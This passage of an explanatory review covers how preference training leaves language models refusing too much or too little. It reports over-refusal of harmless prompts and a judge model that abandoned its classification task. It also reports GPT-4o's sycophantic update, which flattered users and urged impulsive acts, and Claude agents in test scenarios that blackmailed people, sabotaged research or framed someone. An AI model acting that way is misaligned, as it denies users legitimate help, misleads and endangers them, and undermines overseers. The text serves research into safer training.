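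| Safe responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B: refused / complied | Mistral 7B: refused / complied |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and reasons | 61% / 2% | 51% / 0% |
| Statement only | 52% / 2% | 44% / 1% |
| Reasons only | 29% / 6% | 25% / 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 20% / 5% | 17% / 8% |

Dropping the statement halved over-refusal. Under-refusal rose by a few percentage points on this test, but on four sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both parts. Reasons that name the request work even better, perhaps because the model can learn more about what is wrong from "counterfeiting money is illegal" than from "such behaviour is illegal".

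Over-refusal may depend less on the wording of a refusal than on its repetition. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every reasons-only response, and Llama's refusal rate on XSTest prompts rose from 29% to 56%, almost as high as with the stock statement. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one lowered the rate from 61% to 45%. A fixed opening seems to give the model a single, easily learned response to anything that looks dangerous.

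In another test, they added the refusal statement only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. With "shoot" as the chosen word, compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The drops for "drug", "kill" and "steal" were 6 to 12 points, or three to six questions out of 50. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was the chosen one, which means much of that drop did not depend on choosing "money".

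These experiments give the clearest causal evidence that over-refusal can arise without labelling errors, because they keep the prompts and the decisions to refuse fixed. However, the remedy won't suit every developer, because the kind of hard refusal Mu and colleagues wanted gives no reasons.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* instead changes how a model reasons before it answers. The method is based on the premise that safety-trained models often refuse as soon as one reading of a prompt seems dangerous, and that their reasoning merely confirms the decision. On harmful prompts, the training therefore rewards harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and separately rewards a safe final answer. Exploring the dangerous reading is meant to help the model recognise when a prompt has a harmless one.

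The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on the same data with a reward for the final answer alone. The extra reward helped, but this doesn't show that the reasoning worked as intended. The measure also gives too much credit to models that do well on only one of the two. It is the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71.

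An earlier version gave each response one reward for its reasoning and answer combined. The reasoning then became more harmful on harmless prompts too, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Behaviour rewarded on one kind of prompt had again spread to another. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately largely prevented this, though a developer who shows users the reasoning would still have to deal with its harmful content.

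### One explanation or several

Trigger phrases and stock wording could both cause over-refusal through similar gradients. The gradient of log π(y | x) depends on both the prompt x and the answer y, so two training examples can have similar gradients because their prompts share phrases or their answers open with the same words.

A control experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this view. They measured the share of the gradients' total strength that lay in the ten main directions. It was 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers, 57% for the same prompts with refusals, and 78% for harmful prompts with those same refusals. The shared refusals account for part of the concentration, and the harmful prompts add to it.

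But gradients can't fully explain this effect of wording, because Kim and Kim also found it without any training, when they put a few example conversations in the prompt. Llama refused 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the examples contained both a refusal statement and reasons, compared with 19% when they contained only reasons. So the model must also pick up the pattern from the examples in its prompt.

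It is also unclear how much of this is separate from the problem of missing comparisons described earlier. The contrastive, matched and projected methods all use extra harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they partly fill a gap in the data. The wording experiments don't fill that gap because they add no prompts. Researchers could connect the two lines of work by measuring gradients in models trained on reasons alone and checking whether projection still helps those models.

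### Telling a labelling fault from a generalisation fault

Suppose a model refuses the Python question. A developer can start by finding the most similar training prompts and having careful people relabel them under the governing policy. If the original labels wrongly favour refusing harmless questions about stopping programs, they are at least part of the cause. If they favour answering such questions, as in Lu and colleagues' test with XSTest, the labels for those prompts are not the cause. If all the similar prompts are threats that the model should refuse, the model has extended those refusals to harmless questions that the data doesn't cover.

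If training used a reward model, its scores can help locate the cause of over-refusal. If the reward model scores the answer above the refusal but the policy refuses anyway, something went wrong in training the policy. If it scores the refusal higher, the labels may be flawed, or the reward model may have generalised badly from correct ones.

Retraining gives firmer evidence. The developer can correct only the suspect labels and see whether the model refuses less often. The developer can then restore the original labels and change only the wording of the refusals in the training data, as Kim and Kim did. Each version needs several runs because results vary by chance.

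Even then, both causes may contribute, because the model generalizes from wrong labels just as it does from correct ones. A label that wrongly favours refusing the Python question also teaches the model to refuse similar harmless questions. It may do so more strongly than a correct refusal of the murder question, because the harmless questions are more similar to each other than to the murder question. Correcting a few labels could therefore reduce refusals on many prompts that were never mislabelled.

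## How preference training leaves a model too willing to comply

Preference training can also make a model help with requests it should refuse. If workers mislabel most comparisons on one kind of harmful prompt, training will favour helping with such prompts. But refusals can also become rarer when every label is a fair answer to the question the labeller was asked. This can happen when both answers in a pair are harmful, when both are refusals, or when the labels record what users enjoy reading.

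### When both answers are harmful

Suppose a model responds to the murder question with detailed instructions 50% of the time, vague instructions 30% and a refusal 20%. A worker compares the two sets of instructions and correctly marks the vague ones as less harmful. The DPO loss for this pair depends only on the probabilities of those two answers, not on the probability of a refusal.

In the simplest case, training would adjust each reply's score separately, raising the score of the vague instructions and lowering that of the detailed ones by the same amount. When the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 (with β at 1), the model gives detailed instructions 15% of the time, gives vague ones 68% of the time, and refuses 17% of the time. The instructions are less useful to a murderer, but the model gives instructions of either kind slightly more often than before.

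The outcome depends on how often the model gave each kind of answer before training. If it had given detailed instructions 70% of the time and vague ones 10%, the same training would have raised refusals from 20% to 27%. The pair contains no information about whether the model should refuse. Such pairs may be common in older data, since Chehbouni and colleagues judged almost 44% of the preferred answers in their sample of Anthropic's comparisons to be harmful.

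### Adding a safety label to each answer

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked workers to label each answer as harmful or harmless as well as ranking the answers. They used both kinds of label to train a *cost model*, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. If H is the more harmful answer in a pair and L the less harmful one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(C(H) − C(L)) − log σ(s_H C(H)) − log σ(s_L C(L))

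C is the cost, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

Costs of 3 and 1 for the two sets of murder instructions fit the comparison as well as costs of −1 and −3, because the gap is 2 either way. But both answers are labelled harmful, so the last two terms add 0.36 to the loss in the first case and 4.36 in the second. Training therefore pushes the cost model to rate the vague instructions as better than the detailed ones but still unacceptable.

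Dai and colleagues then trained the policy to maximise a separate helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. This drop can't be attributed to the safety labels alone, because the researchers also added new red-teaming prompts before the second and third rounds. Comparisons still seem useful alongside the labels, since harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from a plain safety classifier.

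*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the cost model penalises harmless answers containing phrases such as "lock picking" because the comparisons outweigh the safety labels. Six answers to one prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six labels. This counting argument is doubtful, because the loss above reuses both answers' safety labels for every pair. But the examples show that a cost model trained with safety labels can still be overcautious.

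Developers can also use safety labels to edit the pairs before running DPO. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs in which the chosen answer is more helpful. It keeps a pair if the chosen answer is safe, swaps the answers if only the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe, because an ideal policy would never give either answer. It also requires a wider gap, Δ, between a safe answer and an unsafe one. With Δ at 2, the push on such a pair starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5. Kim and colleagues conclude that this works better than only removing the pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe.

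*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a stricter filter that removes pairs whose chosen answer fails a fixed safety threshold and pairs whose answers are about equally safe.

If every answer the model writes to a prompt is harmful, filtering discards all of that prompt's pairs and so removes the prompt from training. These are the prompts the model handles worst. To train on them, the developer has to get safe answers from somewhere else.

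### When both answers are refusals

Suppose a model already refuses the murder question 80% of the time. It gives two differently worded refusals, each with probability 0.40, and helps with probability 0.20. A labeller prefers the first refusal to the second, and DPO trains the model on that pair.

| Reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Rejected refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
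| Help with the murder | 0.20 | 0.55 |

With β at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25 because the chosen refusal is now 3.5 times as likely as the rejected one. But the total probability of refusing has also dropped, from 0.80 to 0.45.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the loss improves while the chosen answers become less likely. Similar replies share parameters, so when the chosen and rejected replies are both refusals, making the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. If training adjusted each reply's score separately, the chosen refusal would become more likely.

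Razin and colleagues explain the effect most simply for replies of a single token. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called a *hidden embedding*, and scores each possible token by taking the dot product of the hidden embedding and the token's own list of numbers. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list.

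Suppose each token's list has only two numbers, and the first measures how negative the word is. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from negative words. Adding this difference to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which helps "No", so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

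Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in small experiments that trained models on a single prompt asking whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

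They then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt. A judge identified the refusals, which counted as better than compliance. If both replies refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. The models had already had some safety training, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

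After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain them, because the data contained nothing that rewarded helpfulness. The reward model's preferences about refusals can't explain them either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

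Razin and colleagues also trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals and, separately, on only the pairs with two compliant answers. Refusals fell in both cases, much as they had with the full dataset. The drop after training on compliant pairs is direct evidence that training a model to prefer one harmful answer over another can make it refuse less.

### Finding the pairs that cause the damage

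Displacement tends to be worst when the model represents the two answers similarly. To measure this, let a be the average hidden embedding over the tokens of the chosen answer, and b the average for the rejected answer. The score is

score = a · b − a · a

Suppose a is (2, 1). A rejected refusal with b at (2, 1.5) scores 0.5, while a rejected set of instructions with b at (−1, 2) scores −5. The first pair's higher score is a sign that training on it may lower the probability of the chosen answer. This score is the length-normalised version of Razin and colleagues' *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. The original adds up the embeddings instead of averaging them, so a long rejected answer tends to score high just because it is long.

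The researchers tested the original score on groups of 512 answer pairs from UltraFeedback. Chosen answers lost more probability during training in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses, so two answers can be worded quite differently and still cause displacement.

For the safety data, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. Training with DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores, so a developer who knows which answers are refusals could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs.

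Another remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π(A | x), to the DPO loss to directly reward the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. This prevented the drop in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering did. The worked example suggests a possible reason. When the probability of the chosen refusal falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the added term rises by only 0.13 while the DPO loss falls by 0.44, so with equal weights the combined loss still falls.

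Changing the DPO loss also helps only partly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested a modified loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a summarisation task. The chosen answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO.

Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO clearly reduced the probability of the chosen answers in Gemma 2, the model for which they plot it. Yet DPO led to fewer harmful answers and more refusals of harmless prompts across the eight families. The lost probability must have gone mostly to other safe answers.

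The difference may arise because Cherednichenko and Klypa began with base models that they had trained only on general instructions, which had few refusals to lose. Their data also probably contained many more pairs with one safe and one harmful answer. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

### When style gives away the label

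Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that getting safe answers from a stronger model can work very badly. They gave some supervised safety training to six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, changing only where the answers came from and how the preferred one was chosen.

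The table shows the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial test prompts to which a model gives an answer graded harmful. The averages are across the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| The one people chose in the original dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
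| The one people chose in the original dataset | The one people rejected | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of 11 models' answers, by reward model | Worst of the same answers | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own answers, by reward model | Worst of its own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

The same methods of building pairs made almost no difference to scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. A developer who looked only at those tests would have had no reason to avoid GPT-4o's answers.

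The training loss would not have revealed the problem either. It fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, but stayed fairly high and declined slowly when training used the model's own ranked answers. Wang and colleagues think that, with GPT-4o's answers always chosen, the models could lower the loss by favouring its style, whatever the answers contained. Once a model favours the chosen answers by a margin of 5, each pair's weight in the gradient is below 1% of its maximum, so the model learns little more about safety from the pairs.

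To check how easy the shortcut was, they trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from training on pairs that were moderately hard to separate. Very hard pairs produced less safe models, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety, as with Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals.

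It isn't clear what the models picked up on. Training on pairs that set a human-chosen answer against a model's own had given an attack success rate of 51%, and Wang and colleagues tried three repairs to these pairs. Matching the average length of the answers brought the rate to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and matching how relevant the answers were to the prompt left it at 53%. "Style" therefore refers to whatever differences remain between the answers.

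The labels may also explain the excess compliance. In the first three rows of the table, the source of an answer determined its label, and nobody checked whether the chosen answer was safer. The models already had some safety training, so some of their own answers to harmful prompts must have been refusals. Some pairs would then have contained two refusals, or even a refusal labeled as worse than a harmful answer.

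The results for the pool of 11 models support this explanation. The pool included GPT-4o's answers, but a reward model decided which answers were best, and the average attack success rate was 22% instead of 54%. The damage may have come less from including GPT-4o's answers than from preferring them by default. But the pool also mixed many styles among both the preferred and rejected answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

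### Why two experiments seem to disagree

At first glance, the results of two papers conflict on whether to train a model on its own answers. Razin and colleagues got bad results with a model's own answers and good ones with SORRY-Bench's "gold" data, in which people had labelled answers from a variety of models. Training on the gold data made the chosen answers more probable and did not reduce refusals. Wang and colleagues got their best results with a model's own answers and their worst with answers from other sources.

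Both datasets consisted of the model's own answers, but the two groups paired them differently, which explains much of the disagreement. Razin and colleagues took two replies from a model that usually refused, so most pairs contained two nearly identical refusals. Wang and colleagues took several replies from a less thoroughly trained model and kept the best and the worst, which probably differed much more in safety.

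The outside answers also differed. In the gold data, both the chosen and the rejected answers came from a mixture of models, and people labelled them by content. In Wang and colleagues' worst datasets, one source supplied all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones. Their closest equivalent to the gold data, the original dataset with its human labels, gave an average attack success rate of 26%, less than half the rate for GPT-4o's answers, so the two papers agree on this point.

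The choice of measure accounts for some of the rest. Razin and colleagues counted refusals. Wang and colleagues' main measure counted only answers that a judge gave the highest harm score, so a rambling, useless reply did not count against the model even if it never refused. They also checked for standard refusal phrases. By that measure, Llama 2 failed to refuse 66% of the time after training on its own ranked answers and 64% after training on GPT-4o's, although the judge rated only 10% and 53% of the answers as seriously harmful. For the other five models, training on their own answers gave better results than training on GPT-4o's on both measures.

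In all six of Wang and colleagues' models, training on the model's own ranked answers led to fewer harmful replies than training on the human-labelled pairs. The reward model may have labelled safety more consistently than people did, the best and worst answers may have been further apart than those in the human-labelled pairs, or models may learn more from text that they are likely to write. No experiment described here varies these factors one at a time.

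Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, came closer, but they studied general helpfulness instead of safety. They used the same reward model to label pairs of a model's own answers and pairs of other models' answers. On a helpfulness test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9 points from its own answers and 3 from other models' answers. Zephyr, a less developed model, gained 6 points from its own answers and 13 from other models' answers. After one round of training on other models' answers, however, Zephyr gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits more from refining what it already does.

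Preference training can fail even when it uses the model's own answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one of them, the model generated the pairs itself and ranked them almost perfectly by the end of training, but it then refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The model tended strongly to comply, and being able to rank a refusal above a harmful answer doesn't mean a model will write the refusal itself.

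These results suggest that the two answers in a pair should differ clearly in safety and as little as possible in everything else. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a recent Japanese model. The developers generated several answers from the model itself, had a judge score their safety from 1 to 5, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This approach fits the evidence, though nobody has yet shown how much each step contributes.

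Researchers have only partly tested these findings on newer models. Cherednichenko and Klypa included recent families such as Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, but they compared training losses on one dataset, not ways of building pairs. Their largest model had 12 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether displacement or stylistic shortcuts affect much larger models to the same degree.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

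In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw this as a safety concern, particularly around mental health and emotional dependence on the model. Such replies are a form of under-refusal when the model's policy requires it to withhold that encouragement.

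The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company believes the changes in this update together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

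A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without any change to the main signal. A user wants to quit a job in a rage. A candid reply scores 1 point higher than an agreeable one on the main signal, and the agreeable reply scores 2 points higher on user approval. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the candid reply scores 0.7 higher overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 higher. Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives the candid reply 99.9% of the time under the first weights and 12% of the time under the second.

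A thumbs-up accurately records that someone liked a reply, but the developer in this example uses it to estimate whether the reply was good for them. The users have made no labelling errors, and collecting more ratings would measure their approval more precisely without making it a better measure of quality. People also usually rate a reply before they find out how its advice turns out, which widens the gap between approval and quality. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

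The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but its measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to score well on those. The company's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

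OpenAI completed the release on April 25. Two days later, it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the user ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had seemed to help when tested separately, so removing only the ratings might not have fixed the whole problem.

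## Grading by written policy, AI judge and stated reasons

A language model can be given a written policy before it compares two answers, and it will apply the same text to every pair. This eliminates misclicks and differences between workers' standards. It does little about misreadings, because a judge that misapplies the policy to one kind of prompt will usually do so every time. Random label flips become rarer, and systematic errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

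### From a list of principles to a full policy

Constitutional AI, the 2022 Anthropic method described earlier, was an early step in this direction. Its written principles guided only the judge that labelled the pairs, so the model being trained learned about them indirectly, through the judge's preferences.

*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the rules to the model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Developers add the rules for the relevant category of harm to each prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult them. The model writes out its step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, and then an answer. A judge that also has the rules filters out unsafe answers. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune on the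 remaining examples, so the model must learn to recall the rules unaided. After that, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct refusals.

That reward still divides requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts that ask o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which is slightly blunter. The refusal protects nobody, since anyone can reword a question.

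### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's *safe-completions* method, which it used to train GPT-5, grades what the model writes. The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment but teaches the model to choose between three ways of responding:

- A *direct answer* gives the user everything they asked for. The Python question gets one.
- A *safe-completion* stays at a general level and leaves out details that someone could act on. A question about the tactics of car thieves gets a broad overview of well-known methods.
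- A *refusal with redirection* declines, briefly explains why and offers something safer. The murder question gets this response.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. An answer now counts as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example by giving a procedure or helping with troubleshooting. Explicit intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

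During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The total reward is

r = h × s

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, and a minor one scores between 0 and the maximum. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting alternatives. The rule-based rewards described earlier add safety points to a helpfulness score, so high helpfulness can partly offset a violation. Multiplying the two scores instead gives any answer with a safety score of 0 a total reward of 0.

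The table gives invented scores for three possible answers to a *dual-use* question, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. The last two columns show what happens when the safety grader makes a mistake.

| Answer | Correct scores | Safe overview wrongly scored 0.3 | Unsafe full answer wrongly scored 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
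| High-level overview | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.60 |

With correct scores, the overview gets three times the reward of the refusal. The refusal ranks first if the overview's safety score falls below 0.33, and the unsafe answer ranks first if its own safety score rises above 0.67.

Underrating the overview does more damage than the table suggests, because this single mistake about a safe answer increases both over-refusal and under-refusal. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three answers a third of the time and β is 0.1. Under the formula given earlier, the best policy chooses the overview 97% of the time when the scores are correct. If the grader instead gives the overview 0.3, the best policy refuses 38% of the time and gives the unsafe full answer 31% of the time, up from about 1%.

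The grader has more room for error on plainly harmless questions. If a full answer to the Python question has a helpfulness score of 0.9, the grader would have to score its safety below 0.22 before a bare refusal could outscore it. Mistakes about helpfulness matter too. A courteous, well-explained refusal that scores 0.7 for indirect helpfulness would beat the overview in the table even with perfect safety scores.

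### How safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and changed only the type of safety training. In the other, they compared two released models: o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so only the controlled comparison isolates the effect of the type of safety training.

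The models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model classified each prompt by intent and checked whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. It also rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The table shows how the safe-completion model differed from the refusal-trained one.

| Intent of the prompt | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3: safety |
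|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

GPT-5's safe answers were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of prompt.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives score 3. A model that redirects users therefore scores higher than one that only refuses, even if it reveals no more about the forbidden task. The gains were small on benign prompts, where over-refusal occurs, and the researchers report average helpfulness for these prompts instead of a refusal rate.

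In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A grader that could not see the policy rated how severe the unsafe answers were, and both safe-completion models had a smaller share of serious failures. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

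Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy also rated the safe-completion model as safer and more helpful, so the improvement was not just a product of how OpenAI's AI judge applied that policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with the rest tied. For GPT-5 and o3, the corresponding figures were 90% and 85% for safety, and 56% and 32% for helpfulness.

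### When a general answer is still unsafe

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the assumption behind the invented scores above, that a high-level overview is safe. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, gave them to 20 models and sorted the replies to the dual-use versions by type. A judge rated 58% of the high-level answers and 52% of the direct answers unsafe. It rated only 19% unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in detail.

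An overview can still reveal a weak point or explain why an attack works. But models may give more general answers when a prompt is especially risky, so the 58% doesn't show that being general made the answers worse. The judge's harm scores were also further from people's scores on dual-use prompts than on the others. If the pattern is real, a safety grader that treats missing detail as evidence of safety would reward many harmful overviews.

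A model can also answer unsafely when it can identify the appropriate kind of response. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of response was appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 often recommended a limited answer or a refusal. Some other models more often recommended answering without restriction, which suggests that they didn't detect the risk at all.

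### Storing the judgements behind each label

A judge's verdict is hard to audit when it comes without reasons. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes *Symbolic Preference Labeling*, which records the smaller judgements behind each label. The language model Llama 3.3 70B assigns every prompt one of ten topics and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. It also answers four questions about each reply, including whether the reply is a refusal.

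Eight handwritten rules convert these judgements into a verdict on each reply. The possible verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The reply with the higher-ranked verdict becomes the chosen answer. If the verdicts tie, or no rule applies to one of the replies, the method produces no label.

If Llama classifies the Python question as "benign", then under the rules the command counts as helpful compliance and the apology as an unjustified refusal, so the command is preferred. If Llama classifies the question as "violence" because of the word "kill", it counts as a request for a violent method. The command is then harmful compliance and the apology a justified refusal, so the label flips. Anyone can recompute that label from the stored judgements, but they will get the same wrong result every time.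 The mistake affects every pair for that prompt because all replies to a prompt share one set of judgements about it.

Lyu and Rahmani used a logic solver to prove that two rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same reply, but the proof can't show whether a question is really about violence.

To check Llama's judgements, the researchers had six people annotate 200 prompts. Where the people had a clear view and Llama gave a usable answer, the two agreed 76% of the time on whether a prompt asked for explicit steps. In all 43 disagreements, Llama detected a request for steps that the people didn't see. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can cause a good answer to be labelled "harmful compliance". Llama also wrongly detected an educational purpose in 36 prompts, which can push labels in the opposite direction. The researchers didn't measure how many final labels these errors changed.

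Llama gave no usable judgement for eight of the 200 prompts, all among the 22 marked in the annotation data as both harmful and about self-harm. Instead of filling in the form, Llama declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the user to seek help. Its task was only to classify the text, though such a reply might be good for a person in distress. The training prompts produced no such failures. In a larger dataset, these failures could remove comparisons on a topic where mistakes are especially dangerous.

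The researchers used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 465 pairs, repeating the training five times. On average, the trained models refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. The researchers don't report how often Gemma refused before training, so it is hard to tell whether this is an improvement. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which doesn't show whether the other answers were safe or useful.

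In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same Llama model to judge replies directly after reading the rules in plain language. Both methods gave a preference on 443 pairs, and they preferred opposite replies in 93 of them, or 21%. If each of those 93 pairs has a correct label, one of the two methods got it wrong, even though both sets of labels are on record and neither contains a misclick.

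Gemma models trained on the direct labels refused 45.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40.5% for those trained on the rule-based labels. Both refused about 85% of the toxic prompts. Lyu and Rahmani had selected the pairs with the rule-based method, so the result doesn't show that this method is better in general. But how a developer presents a policy to the judge can clearly affect over-refusal.

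### Training on reasons

A judge can select examples in which a model makes the right decision, but those examples may not teach the model why the decision was right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests of misconduct instead of refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an agent in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases.

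Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios similar to the tests and had a judge keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's regular reward model worked even less well. They believe that this model, like Claude, was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations. A judge similar to the model in training can easily miss the same problems.

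The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to act transparently and think carefully about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant made the same kind of decision as before but more often explained the ethics behind it. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The explanations were part of the visible reply, since the researchers had turned off Claude's separate reasoning. The instructions also encouraged deference to people and respect for rules, so the explanations may not account for all of the reduction.

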